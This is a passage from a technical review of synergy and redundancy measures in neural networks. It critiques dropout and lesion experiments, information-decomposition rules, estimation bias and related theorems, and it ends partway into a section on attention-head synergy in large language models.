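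The XOR code with copied halves also shows that synergistic information need not be fragile. No single unit provides any information about the bit, so the average degree of redundancy r, as Gutknecht and colleagues define it, is 0. Losing any single unit does no harm, so the degree of vulnerability v is also 0. The code is more fragile than plain copies in the same number of units only when several units are lost at once.

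### Dropout in networks that learn COPY and XOR

Proca and colleagues trained feedforward networks with two hidden layers of ten units on COPY and on XOR, with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They trained each network until it had learned the gate, then measured it with all its units present.

Dropout raised the redundancy share in the hidden layers of both COPY and XOR networks (P < 0.001). In COPY networks, but not XOR networks, the redundant and synergistic information that the two inputs provided about the first layer fell as the dropout rate rose. In the 2022 preprint of the study, Proca and colleagues attribute this fall to the loss of the second input, which COPY never uses. They therefore conclude that dropout makes a network discard irrelevant information and over-represent relevant information.

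Under the MMI rule, both redundancy and synergy fall when a network starts ignoring one of its inputs. If the first layer preserves two inputs that are independent coin flips, they provide 2 bits about the layer together and 1 bit each alone. MMI counts 1 bit as redundant and 1 bit as synergistic, and I_min gives the same split. Once the network discards the second input, 1 bit remains, all of it unique to the first input. The measured fall in redundancy and synergy therefore supports the claim that the COPY networks stopped carrying the second input, but it does not show that they had combined the two inputs before.

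Proca and colleagues suggest that networks discard the second input because dropout makes it risky to keep. If one unit normally cancels an irrelevant signal carried by another, and dropout removes the first unit, the signal reaches the output. The linear calculation above suggests a simpler cause that could act at the same time. Dropout penalises every weight that carries a signal, and nothing offsets the penalty when the signal doesn't help the prediction.

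The rise in hidden-layer redundancy is more informative for XOR than for COPY. When a COPY network drops its second input, the freed units can duplicate the first input, which may partly explain the rise. Redundancy also rose in the XOR network, which has to keep both inputs.

Redundancy under dropout was also higher in each successive layer, and synergy was highest between the input and the first layer. Proca and colleagues treat this comparison of layers as preliminary because they did not control for the number of sources, which is two in the input and ten in each hidden layer.

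### Removing units after training

For the lesion experiments, Proca and colleagues ranked the units in each hidden layer by their average pairwise synergy. They then removed units from each layer one after another by setting their output to zero, starting with either the most or the least synergistic, and measured performance after each removal. They did this in networks trained without dropout and in networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.5.

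Removing the most synergistic units first did more damage, and the difference was larger for XOR than for COPY. Networks trained with dropout tolerated the loss of more low-synergy units, as one would expect if other units held copies of their information. After training with dropout, XOR networks still lost performance quickly when the most synergistic units were removed first, but COPY networks maintained their performance until more than half of their units were gone.

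The increase in redundancy and the lesion results also appeared in networks with twenty units per layer, which makes it less likely that they depend on a layer being nearly full.

Some of the difference between the gates comes from what they compute. A network can compute COPY with one working unit in each layer. It cannot compute XOR that way, because its output could then only rise or only fall as a weighted sum of the inputs grows. For XOR, the output must rise when one input switches on and fall again when the second one does. At least one layer must therefore have two units that do different things, and both need copies if the network is to keep working after units are removed. This is the same disadvantage as in the survival table, and it would make XOR networks more fragile however their units were ranked.

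The comparison between networks with and without dropout also favors dropout, because a lesion sets units to zero and only the dropout networks were trained that way. Better resistance to lesions therefore doesn't independently confirm that redundancy rose, although the direct measurement of redundancy does.

Performance can also fall when no information is lost. If four units carry the same signal and a lesion removes three, the remaining one still has all the information, but the next layer receives a quarter of its usual input and may respond wrongly. Scaling up the remaining unit's output would repair this damage, but not the loss of half of an XOR code. Proca and colleagues could separate the two kinds of damage by adjusting the weights to the next layer after each lesion and measuring how much performance returns.

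### Synergistic units or informative ones

Proca and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the most synergistic units matter most. These units may together encode more information than other units do individually, the task may need their information in order to combine its inputs, or their information may be easier to disrupt. The study doesn't distinguish among the three, and the first is close to a less interesting explanation, that units with high synergy scores are simply the ones that carry the most information of any kind.

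This could happen under the MMI rule, which sets the synergy of two units to the information that the less informative one adds to the other. A unit that is always off adds nothing, so its synergy with every other unit is zero and it comes last in the ranking. These networks use rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative and quite often end up permanently off. Removing the least synergistic units first would then start with units that do nothing, and performance would stay level for a while. Ranking by total information would put the same units last.

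Two units that are exact copies of each other have zero synergy as a pair, which lowers both of their synergy scores, so units without a copy tend to score higher. Ranking units by synergy may therefore partly separate those with a backup from those without one, and lacking a backup would also predict how much damage removing a unit causes. In that case, the network would still be fragile to the loss of high-scoring units, but because they have no backup, not because they encode information jointly with other units.

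Several controls would help:

- Leave out the units that are always off before comparing the two orders of removal.
- Remove units in order of the information each carries alone, I(Xᵢ;Y), and in random order. If the first of these does as much damage as removal by synergy, the synergy score adds nothing.
- Compare units that carry the same amount of information alone but differ in synergy. This is the most direct test, because only the quantity in question varies.
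- Rank units by I(Xᵢ;Y | all other units), the information lost with each one. This is the quantity that Gutknecht and colleagues sum to obtain v.

The matched comparison would be hard with ten units per network, since few pairs would match. It would be more practical to pool many networks or to predict the damage from both quantities at once.

Evidence from larger networks counts somewhat against the deflating alternative. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time from networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The mutual information between a unit and the image's class was generally a poor predictor of how much removing the unit hurt performance, though the two were somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR10 network. Class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly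 a unit responds to one class than to the others, did no better. Its rank correlation with the drop in performance was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR10 network.

Informative units are therefore not necessarily important ones. But Morcos and colleagues measured information about the class, whereas the synergy scores of Proca and colleagues concern the next layer. The layers Morcos and colleagues studied also had up to 2,048 units, so losing one would rarely matter much. In a ten-unit layer, the contrast between a working unit and a dead one could easily dominate the results. The lesion results establish that a high synergy score predicts more damage when a unit is removed from these small networks, but not yet that synergy is the reason.

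### Copies in larger networks

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found evidence of copying without computing any information measure, contrary to their prediction. They wanted to know which training methods make a network modular, meaning that its units fall into groups with similar functions. They trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. Some networks varied in dropout, from 0.05 to 0.7, and others in weight decay, which penalises squared weights, or in the L1 penalty, which penalises their absolute size.

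Lange and colleagues scored how similar every pair of units in each layer was, in eight different ways, and searched for the grouping with the greatest contrast between similarity within groups and similarity across them. Dropout sharpened the groups far more than either penalty did, although the researchers had expected it to blur them by spreading functions over many units. The number of groups barely changed, so the sharper contrast had to come from units within a group becoming more alike. The researchers describe these units as near-copies, which may form because a copy can supply similar information to the next layer when dropout removes a unit.

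Proca and colleagues cite this result as support for their own. Because it is based on similarity between units, it doesn't depend on MMI, on binning or on a layer of only ten units. However, the effect was strongest for measures that compare how units respond to inputs, and measures that compare how units affect the output produced largely different groups. Two units that respond alike may therefore not be interchangeable for the rest of the network, and a lesion is needed to test whether one can replace the other.

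Morcos and colleagues had already proposed in 2018 that networks could cope with dropout by copying information, and that a network should make only as many copies as it needs at the dropout rate it trains with. If a network has two copies, dropping 10 per cent of the units removes both in 1 per cent of cases, while dropping half of the units removes both in 25 per cent.

To test the limit, they trained networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some on the true labels and some on random labels that the network could only memorise. They then removed a growing fraction of units in random order, and repeated this with several orders. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the fraction removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on the true labels.

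The COPY networks of Proca and colleagues fit this pattern. They were trained with a dropout rate of 0.5, and their performance held until more than half of the units were removed. But the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on true labels were about equally robust whichever of the three dropout rates was used. When a task has a simple structure and the layers are wide, the solution may already be robust, and the choice among moderate dropout rates may matter little.

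*Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) reports that dropout promotes condensation, in which the input weights of different units line up in the same direction. It found condensation with two types of activation function, in both curve fitting and image classification. Units with aligned weights respond to the same combination of inputs, so a condensed network is equivalent to a narrower one. The paper suggests that this lower effective complexity may be why such networks generalise well. Condensation is what one would expect if units were becoming copies of each other, but aligned weights do not measure how much information the units share.

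### Dropout in current language models

Dropout is no longer standard in training large language models. Its rate fell over the decade after 2012, from 0.5 in the original paper to 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and the published training details of recent open models such as LLaMA include no dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) explain why in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, usually passes over the data only once, so the model has little opportunity to overfit, the problem dropout was meant to solve.

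One study compared pretraining with and without dropout for BERT and two versions of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters). The models trained without dropout predicted text better, scored higher on a test of grammar (BLiMP) and on question answering after further training, and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Applying dropout only during the first 35 per cent of training also gave worse results than leaving it out. The study kept dropout for fine-tuning, where a model goes over a small dataset several times.

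Liu and colleagues also tried to edit facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method, MEND, which turns a correction into changes to the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. Another, ReFT, which changes the model's internal activations, showed no significant difference between models trained with and without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has more places to change. This agrees with the survival argument, but they did not count the copies, and the models without dropout were also better language models, which might itself make them easier to edit.

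The evidence that the largest models of 2025 and 2026 omit dropout is indirect, because the developers of the leading closed models don't publish full training recipes. It rests on the open models and on Liu and colleagues' description of general practice. The reason for omitting dropout may also weaken as high-quality text becomes scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies models that pass over a fixed collection many times, which do overfit. The remedy it examines varies the prediction problem that the model gets from each text, rather than which units are present, so the argument for copies does not carry over from dropout to this method.

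If most large models pretrain without dropout, the results on logic gates are a poor guide to how much redundancy to expect in those models. When researchers switch off attention heads in a language model and other heads compensate, something other than dropout must usually be the cause, because the model did not pretrain with heads missing.

### Other regularisers

Dropout is one of many regularisers, which are methods that restrict training to reduce overfitting so that a network generalises better. The evidence on whether they all favour redundancy is mixed.

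Weight decay is the most widely used alternative to dropout. It should favour copies a little, as in the linear calculation, because sharing a weight equally among k identical units makes the sum of squared weights k times smaller. But this helps only where identical units already exist, and the penalty does not train a network to work without them. This fits the results of Lange and colleagues, who expected weight decay to have no effect but found that it sharpened the groups of similar units, though much less than dropout did.

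In the networks that learned modular addition, by contrast, Clauw and colleagues describe a larger peak in synergy at moderate weight decay, though its size is uncertain and synergy fell again as the networks generalised. The two studies are compatible, because weight decay could help a network find a synergistic solution and later simplify it. Measuring only finished networks would miss the first effect.

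Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations over a batch of examples, looks more like dropout. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR10 networks trained with it withstood the removal of units much better. Their units were less selective for single classes but carried more information about the class. A layer can't carry more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits about which of ten classes an image belongs to. If the layer as a whole carries about the same amount with and without batch normalisation, more information in each unit means a higher average degree of redundancy. Morcos and colleagues did not compute redundancy, so this is an inference.

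Dropout trains a network to give the right answer when some units are missing, which favours redundant copies of information. The SynIB penalty of Kontras and colleagues instead trains it to become unsure when a modality is missing, which favours information that only the combination of modalities provides. The general claim that regularisers favour redundancy is therefore too broad. Other regularisers should have the same effect as dropout only to the extent that they also penalise the network during training when losing a unit harms its output.

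## What the measures can mistake for synergy

The findings on harder tasks, several modalities and dropout depend mostly on the synergy and redundancy shares that Proca and colleagues computed for pairs of units. These shares can be high or rise even when no units are cooperating. This can result from the MMI and I_min rules, the averaging, the estimation or the statistical tests.

### Units that carry separate facts

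In the two-bit copy, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, and the target is the pair, Y = (X₁, X₂). Each source provides 1 bit about Y, and together they provide 2 bits. Since each source covers a different coin, the natural decomposition is 1 bit of unique information from each, with no redundancy or synergy. MMI instead sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts the sources provide individually, which is 1 bit. This leaves no unique information, so the other bit is counted as synergy. I_min gives the same result, because either source lowers the surprise of every outcome from 2 bits to 1.

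*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* reports that Harder and colleagues raised this objection soon after Williams and Beer published I_min. Both rules compare amounts of information and ignore its content, so their agreement in the experiments doesn't show that they are free of this fault.

The fault matters here because the target is the whole next layer, which can keep many separate facts at once. Suppose the next layer preserves everything that two units carry. MMI synergy then reduces to

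S = H(X₁,X₂) − max{ H(X₁), H(X₂) }.

This formula measures only how independently the units vary. It does not depend on the task or on what the next layer does with the two signals, and its value can never exceed half of the joint information.

A layer of ten units shows the size of the effect. Each unit carries one signal, a fair coin flip, and the next layer keeps all the signals. No unit combines signals in any row of this table.

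| Separate signals in the layer | Units per signal | Synergy share | Redundancy share | Synergy minus redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| 2 | 5 and 5 | 28% | 72% | −44 points |
| 3 | 4, 3 and 3 | 37% | 63% | −27 points |
| 10 | 1 each | 50% | 50% | 0 |

(The shares follow MMI for each of the 45 pairs, averaged over the pairs.)

The synergy share rises from 28 to 37 per cent when the layer carries a third signal. A network has to carry that extra signal when it moves from 2-bit to 3-bit XOR. The decision tasks fit the same pattern, because a network that can do an incongruent pair has to carry signals from both modalities, while a network that forgets its first task doesn't have to.

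In recurrent networks, a unit that only retains information about its own past has the same effect. If two Gaussian units never interact, and each one's activation has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one step earlier, each provides 1.2 bits about the layer's next state and together they provide 2.4 bits. MMI counts half of that total as synergy.

A test that Riedl and Rosas describe for emergence has this weakness too. The sources are the present states of two parts of a system, the target is their joint state a moment later, and positive synergy counts as evidence that the pair can predict something no single part can. Two coins that never interact and keep their values pass the test under MMI with one full bit of synergy. Neither coin alone predicts the joint state, but few people would call that emergence. Riedl's own experiment, on groups of language-model agents, used MMI, but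 he took the sensible precautions of repeating it with a second redundancy measure and with a null model that allows for each series' dependence on its own past.

The target can also be the digit an image shows. If one unit responds to digits of 5 or more and another to odd digits, each provides 1 bit about the digit, and together they provide 1.97 bits. Both MMI and I_min count 0.97 bits as synergy, although the units have only specialised in different properties. Such specialisation could explain part of the rise in synergy that Tax and colleagues found with I_min during training. They saw the same pattern with newer redundancy measures, so specialisation is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

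### Rules that separate the two cases

Of the 19 rules that *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* compares, 13 give independent sources no redundancy in the two-bit copy. Among the 13 is the rule of Bertschinger and colleagues, which researchers on multimodal models already use. It defines the unique information of the first source as

U₁ = min I_Q(X₁;Y | X₂),

where the minimum runs over every joint distribution Q that leaves each source's own relationship with the target unchanged. In the two-bit copy the target fixes both sources, so only the true distribution qualifies. U₁ is then 1 bit, and by symmetry so is U₂, which leaves no redundancy and no synergy.

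*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies Bertschinger's rule to the steps of a model's reasoning and gives an example that is easy to check. The target is three coins. The first source holds coin 1, coin 2, and coin 3 scrambled with a random bit. The second source holds coin 2 and the random bit. The rule gives 1 bit unique to the first source, 1 bit redundant and 1 bit synergistic. MMI gives the same values because the second source has no unique information. If the target also includes a fourth coin, which only the second source holds, Bertschinger's rule adds 1 bit unique to that source and changes nothing else. MMI instead gives 2 bits of redundancy, 2 bits of synergy and no unique information for either source.

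The choice of rule would therefore change only some of Proca and colleagues' results. The next table shows the information the two inputs of a logic gate provide about the first layer, depending on what that layer keeps.

| What the first layer keeps | Information from both inputs | Synergy share, MMI | Synergy share, Bertschinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first input only | 1 bit | 0% | 0% |
| Both inputs, separately | 2 bits | 50% | 0% |
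| How many inputs are 1 | 1.5 bits | 67% | 67% |
| Whether the inputs differ (XOR) | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

Where the layer really combines its inputs, the rules agree. They differ only in the second row, where it passes them on unchanged.

Some theorists doubt that the two-bit copy is a fault. The target has four outcomes, A (00), B (01), C (10) and D (11). If the outcome is A, the first source rules out C and D, and the second rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so they do share something. A rule by Makkeh and colleagues uses such shared exclusions to calculate redundancy from how much the probability of the true outcome rises for an observer who knows only that at least one of the two observed source values is correct. Here that observer can rule out only D, so the probability of A rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the redundancy is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

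| Rule | Redundant | Unique to each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI and I_min | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The values are bits for the two-bit copy.)

Bertschinger's rule also has critics, some of whom argue that it overestimates redundancy because the distributions it searches can make the sources look more correlated than they are. It handles only two sources, but that would have been enough for the main results of Proca and colleagues, which use pairs. Searching over distributions is slower than computing MMI, though it should be manageable for networks with only a few activation patterns. For the decision tasks, Venkatesh and Schamberg have proposed a Gaussian rule that allows a target of several numbers and assigns no redundancy to independent sources in the copy case.

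Two other remedies take less work. One is to use each unit of the next layer as the target in turn. A unit that copies X₁ then shows no synergy, and Barrett proved that many rules give the same result in this case when the variables are Gaussian. The other is to subtract the redundancy share from the synergy share. This difference depends only on Shannon's mutual information, so it is the same under every rule, and it is zero in the two-bit copy. As the table of ten units shows, its average over pairs still rises when a layer carries more separate signals, because fewer pairs are copies. Only an average above zero would show that pairs provide more information together than the sum of what their units provide alone.

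### Shares that change without a change in synergy

As the AND gate showed, synergy's share of the total can rise without any new synergy if the total falls. For example, 0.2 bits is 20 per cent of 1 bit and 40 per cent of 0.5 bits. Proca and colleagues state that they show proportions, but a reader cannot work out the number of bits from them.

Synergy's share of the total information can rise without more bits of synergy only if the total falls. Networks that learn 3-bit XOR or an incongruent pair of tasks probably carry more information than before, so normalisation is unlikely to explain their higher share of synergy.

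This worry is more serious for the dropout experiment with the COPY gate, where the share of redundancy can rise without any new copying. If one unit carries the first input and another carries both inputs, the pair has 1 bit of redundancy out of a total of 2 bits, a share of 50 per cent. If dropout then makes the network discard the second input, the pair still has 1 bit of redundancy, but the total falls to 1 bit and the share rises to 100 per cent.

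Redundancy under MMI can also rise because units become equally informative, even if they carry different information. If one unit carries 1 bit and another carries 0.1 bits about something else, the redundancy share under MMI is 9 per cent. If both carry 1 bit about different things, it is 50 per cent. Dropout might make units more equally informative without making them copies of each other. The near-copies that Lange and colleagues found in larger networks are therefore important evidence of real redundancy, because they were found without relying on MMI.

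A harder task that brings dead units into use would also raise the average synergy share, because a unit that is always off has no synergy with any other. If all ten units of a layer carry separate signals, the average share is 50 per cent, but with three of them permanently off it is 23 per cent (counting pairs of dead units as zero). This applies to the logic gates and the arena tasks, but less to the recurrent networks, which used leaky units that respond slightly even to negative input and so rarely go silent.

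The synergy share also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. In the layer with two signals, averaging the shares of all pairs gives 28 per cent, while dividing the average synergy by the average total gives 36 per cent. Proca and colleagues say only that they normalise by mutual information, so anyone replicating their work should state which method they used.

### Parity of three inputs

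In the 3-bit XOR task, as in the three-coin parity example, a pairwise synergy score for information about the correct answer would be zero for every pair. Proca and colleagues avoided this by measuring information about the next layer instead, but their score then depends on how the layer represents the three bits.

Suppose the first layer keeps the number of boxes, from 0 to 3, which is a natural step towards parity for a network that adds up its inputs. The count has an entropy of 1.811 bits. One barrier provides 0.311 bits about it, two provide 0.811 and three provide all of it. The MMI synergy of a pair is therefore 0.5 bits, or 62 per cent of the pair's information. The synergy of all three barriers is the information lost by leaving one out, which is 1 bit, or 55 per cent of the total.

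| What the first layer keeps | Synergy share of a pair of barriers | Synergy share of all three |
|---|---|---|
| The three bits, separately | 50% | 33% |
| The number of boxes | 62% | 55% |
| The parity only | undefined (no information) | 100% |

A pairwise analysis has nothing to measure in a layer that has finished the computation, and it gives a score of 50 per cent to the layer that has done no combining. The three-source measure ranks the layers correctly but detects synergy in the first layer, where there is none.

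The comparison with 2-bit XOR is ambiguous in the same way. If a network ignores the front barrier, only one of the three pairs of rays can score above zero. The average is then 17 per cent for a layer that keeps the two relevant bits separately and 22 per cent for one that counts boxes. When the network uses all three barriers, these averages become 50 and 62 per cent. The average rises sharply for both kinds of layer, so the rise does not show which kind the network has.

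Applying the three-source formula to the three rays would take very little computation, and it would give zero for any network that ignores one ray. A hidden layer of ten units has only 120 triplets, and Riedl and Rosas list analyzing small groups, such as all triplets, as a practical option for hidden layers.

Synergy showed up more strongly in pairs than in larger groups. Proca and colleagues suggest this is because networks limit how many units share a piece of synergistic information, since losing any one of those units would destroy it. If so, pairs would capture much of the synergy in a small layer. This remains an assumption for the 3-bit task, the only task in the study whose answer needs three sources at once.

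### Bins and samples

The logic-gate networks receive only four different inputs and are deterministic after training, so each layer has at most four activation patterns. A modest number of tests is therefore enough to estimate the probabilities. The choice of bins matters more than the number of tests. Suppose two units respond to the four inputs as follows, and the next layer distinguishes all four.

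| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 1, 0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

With three equal bins between 0 and 5, unit A has the same state for the first two inputs, and unit B has the same state for the first and third. Each unit alone provides 1.5 bits and together they provide 2 bits, so the synergy share is 25 per cent. With ten equal bins and the same network, each unit takes a different state for every input, so either unit alone identifies the input. The synergy share is then zero and all the information is redundant.

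Choosing the number of bins amounts to assuming how precisely the next layer can read a unit. This assumption isn't needed for the networks of Ehrlich and colleagues, whose units had only eight possible activation levels.

Proca and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of bins. For each layer of each trained network, they set a range from the quartiles of the activations, which excludes outliers, and divided the samples into 3, 4, 5 or 10 bins with equal counts. The summary statistics were qualitatively similar to the main results, which is good evidence that the direction of the differences does not depend on one set of bins, though it cannot establish their size. The significance levels in this check are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Their 2022 preprint did not yet include the extra binning schemes or the layers of twenty units.

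The arena tasks have far more states, because the agent's position and velocity vary, and there the number of samples matters. Counting how often each joint state occurs, which statisticians call the plug-in estimate, tends to overstate mutual information. Chance makes some combinations more frequent than others, and the estimate treats the difference as real. If X and Y are independent, have K_X and K_Y states, and N is the number of samples, the average overestimate is roughly

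(K_X − 1)(K_Y − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

A pair of units has many more joint states than one unit, so the joint information is overstated the most. MMI subtracts one unit's information from the joint information, so most of the excess is counted as synergy. The next table applies the formula to two units that are unrelated to a target with eight states, using 10,000 samples.

| Bins per unit | Estimated joint information | Estimated synergy | Synergy share |
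|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 bits | 0.003 bits | about 70% |
| 10 | 0.050 bits | 0.045 bits | about 90% |

(The true value of every quantity in bits is zero.)

The error is small in bits and shrinks as the number of samples grows, but the synergy share does not shrink, because its numerator and denominator fall together. Pairs with hardly any real information can therefore have very high synergy shares, and they count as much in the average as other pairs. The bias also grows with the number of states in the target layer, which can differ between networks even when they are all tested on the same configurations, as Proca and colleagues' were. A network that responds differently to a third barrier has more distinct activation patterns than one that ignores it, so the bias would be in the same direction as the finding.

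In their methods section, they name the plug-in estimator and describe no correction for bias. The usual remedy, which Tax and colleagues used, is to subtract the information that remains after shuffling. Riedl and Rosas describe comparison with a permuted null model as common practice for one of their emergence measures, and note that estimates of the O-information have their own biases. For shares, the subtraction should come before the division. Shuffling does not help with the two-bit copy, because the information there is real but the rule puts it in the wrong category.

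Proca and colleagues also say that their results hold with both a discrete and a continuous estimator, but they used the two on different experiments and never on the same recordings. They explain that the continuous estimator, a Gaussian copula, cannot handle the discrete inputs of the logic gates and the arena. They could have binned the activations of the recurrent networks and applied the discrete estimator there, though noisy inputs and 100 test trials would have left few samples per state. Successive time steps within a trial are also similar, so a trial yields fewer independent samples than it has time steps.

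### What the sample sizes count

Most of the tests have a reported sample size of 20, with ten networks per setting. The 20 probably counts both groups in a comparison, such as ten networks with dropout and ten without. This fits the n = 60 reported for the comparison of congruent and incongruent tasks, since two congruent pairs with ten networks each make 20 and four incongruent pairs make 40.

On this reading, each data point is a whole network, not a pair of units. This is the right choice because the 45 pairs within one network are far from independent. In comparisons between separately trained networks, the points are independent in the sense that each network started from its own random weights.

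The paired tests compare the same ten networks after 2-bit XOR and again after 3-bit XOR, which gives 20 measurements but only ten differences. With ten differences, a P value below 0.01 requires a t statistic above 3.25, so the average rise in the synergy share must have exceeded the standard deviation of the individual rises. If the test had treated the data as 20 independent pairs, an average rise of 0.64 standard deviations would have been enough. Reporting the degrees of freedom would show which number of pairs the test used. Ten pairs seems the more natural reading, and the bound it gives is the only information about the size of the effect that the text allows.

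The comparisons between layers use tests for independent samples, although two layers of one network are not independent. This is a minor problem if a network's layers tend to score high or low together, because the tests are then too conservative.

With 60 networks, Proca and colleagues can be confident that retraining the same architecture would again produce a higher synergy share on these incongruent pairs than on these congruent pairs. A claim about incongruent tasks in general rests on only six pairs of tasks, which overlap because they come from four tasks. There are 15 ways to choose two pairs out of six, so if all four incongruent pairs score higher than both congruent pairs, the probability of that arrangement by chance is 1 in 15, or 0.067. Training more networks cannot lower this probability, so adding tasks would strengthen the general claim more than adding random seeds.

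### Why no rule has every desirable property

Theorists may never find a rule that removes all these doubts, because several theorems show that some of the properties they want cannot hold together. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for three properties that ordinary mutual information has. The first is that no part of the decomposition is negative, and the second is that renaming the outcomes changes nothing. The third is the chain rule, which says that the information about a target with two components equals the information about the first plus the information about the second once the first is known.

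The conflict appears with just two independent coin flips, X₁ and X₂. The target consists of X₁ and the XOR of the two flips, and we compute the redundancy of X₁ and X₂ in two orders.

- Start with X₁. The second source provides no information about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once X₁ is known, the first source has nothing left to provide about the XOR, so the redundancy is again zero. The sum is 0 bits.
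- Start with the XOR. Neither source provides any information about it alone, so the redundancy is zero. Once the XOR is known, either source determines X₁ completely, so the remaining bit is fully redundant. The sum is 1 bit.

Swapping the components of a target only renames its outcomes, so the two sums should be equal. They are not, so the three properties cannot all hold, though any two can hold together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* reports a closely related theorem, found independently. Pedro Mediano is an author of that paper and a senior author of the 2024 network study.

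Neither MMI nor I_min satisfies the chain rule. In the two-bit copy, MMI gives zero redundancy about the first coin and zero about the second once the first is known, but 1 bit about the two together. A value computed for a whole layer therefore cannot be broken down into contributions from its units.

With three or more sources, the two-bit copy leads to a contradiction. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coins, let X₃ be their XOR, and let the target contain all three. Any two sources determine the target, which has four outcomes, so each pair forms a two-bit copy once the outcomes are renamed. If a rule gives independent coins no redundancy, no two sources share any information. Each source then provides 1 bit without overlap, for a total of 3 bits. The target has only 2 bits, so some part of the decomposition must be negative. Rauh and colleagues discovered this example, and Matthias and colleagues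 show that the result needs weaker assumptions than the original proof used.

*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) traces the problem to the assumption that the parts must add up to the total, and proposes relaxing it. Any two of the same three coins together determine the third, though neither does alone, so each coin, taken as the target, has 1 bit of synergy from the other two. These add up to 3 bits, but the three coins have only 2 bits of entropy. Synergy scores for different targets therefore can't be added into a total for a network.

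Other theorists would give up different assumptions. Some accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, meaning that a source sometimes makes the true outcome look less likely. Chicharro would let the result depend on how the target is composed, so renaming the target's outcomes could change the result.

The situation is better for pairs of sources than these theorems suggest. The landscape review used an automatic theorem prover to work out from all the known results which of 20 properties can hold together. With two sources, keeping Williams and Beer's original axioms means giving up only the chain rule. Bertschinger's rule already combines non-negative parts with zero redundancy for independent coins, and it has 16 of the properties, more than any other rule in the comparison. The contradiction with three coins is a reason to accept the fault of MMI in an analysis of a whole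 layer at once, but not in an analysis of pairs.

### How much of the experimental claims survives

Proca and colleagues argue that different rules tend to give similar results in practice, but they acknowledge that the rules can disagree strongly in some cases. One such case is a layer that carries several independent signals, which their tasks require.

The rise in measured synergy from 2-bit to 3-bit XOR and its higher share in incongruent tasks are probably real differences between networks, since they appear across random seeds and, for XOR, across several ways of binning. The safest conclusion is that the units of a layer duplicate one another less when the network has to carry more kinds of information. Showing that the units combine these kinds of information would require either a rule that passes the two-bit copy test or synergy that exceeds redundancy on average. Proca and colleagues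 could compute both from the activations of networks they have already trained.

The dropout result is more reliable, because MMI distinguishes copies, which have a redundancy share of 100 per cent, from units that carry separate facts, which have a share of at most 50 per cent. It is still unclear how much of the increase comes from a smaller total or from units becoming equally informative, but this is less of a concern for XOR, where the network has to keep both inputs.

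Removing units with high synergy scores does more damage, so the scores do predict the effect of lesions. This does not show that the units cooperate, because units that carry separate facts also score highly under MMI, and they too have no copies to replace them.

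## Evidence from large language models

A language model has far too many neurons for the pairwise calculations that work in ten-unit layers, so researchers have used larger components as units. They have tested only some of the findings from small networks. They disabled synergistic components in two studies, compared easier with harder questions in one, and varied dropout in none. Xiu and colleagues covered several modalities, but measured synergy between an image and a text, not between units.

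In the most detailed study, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied integrated information decomposition to open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families.

### A synergy score for each attention head

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, every attention head computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the text so far and adds the result to the model's internal state. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues turned this activity into a score in five steps.

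1. They gave the model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that range from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue that shows empathy. The model wrote 100 tokens in response to each.
2. At every token, they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector, which gives a series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, the sources were the two values at one token and the target was the same heads' two values at the next. Of the sixteen terms in the decomposition, they kept persistent redundancy (redundant at both times) and persistent synergy (synergistic at both times).
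4. They averaged over tokens and prompts, then over all pairs that include a given head.
5. They ranked the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

DeepSeek V2 Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. For this model, the units were the experts instead of the heads. In every model, the middle layers scored highest and the early and late layers lowest. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a "synergistic core", after the regions that Luppi and colleagues found in the human brain.

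A vector's length is a crude summary of it. A head could write "Paris" at one token and "London" at the next with vectors of equal length, and the series would show no change. The score is therefore based on how strongly heads act, not on what they contribute, a simplification that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge.

### Independent heads count as synergistic

Two unrelated heads can have high persistent synergy. The paper's methods section gives I_min as its redundancy rule, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI. Rosas is an author of both papers. Under MMI, persistent redundancy is the smallest of the four amounts of information that either head provides about either head's next value. The other fifteen terms can then be calculated, because sums of the terms must equal ordinary mutual informations.

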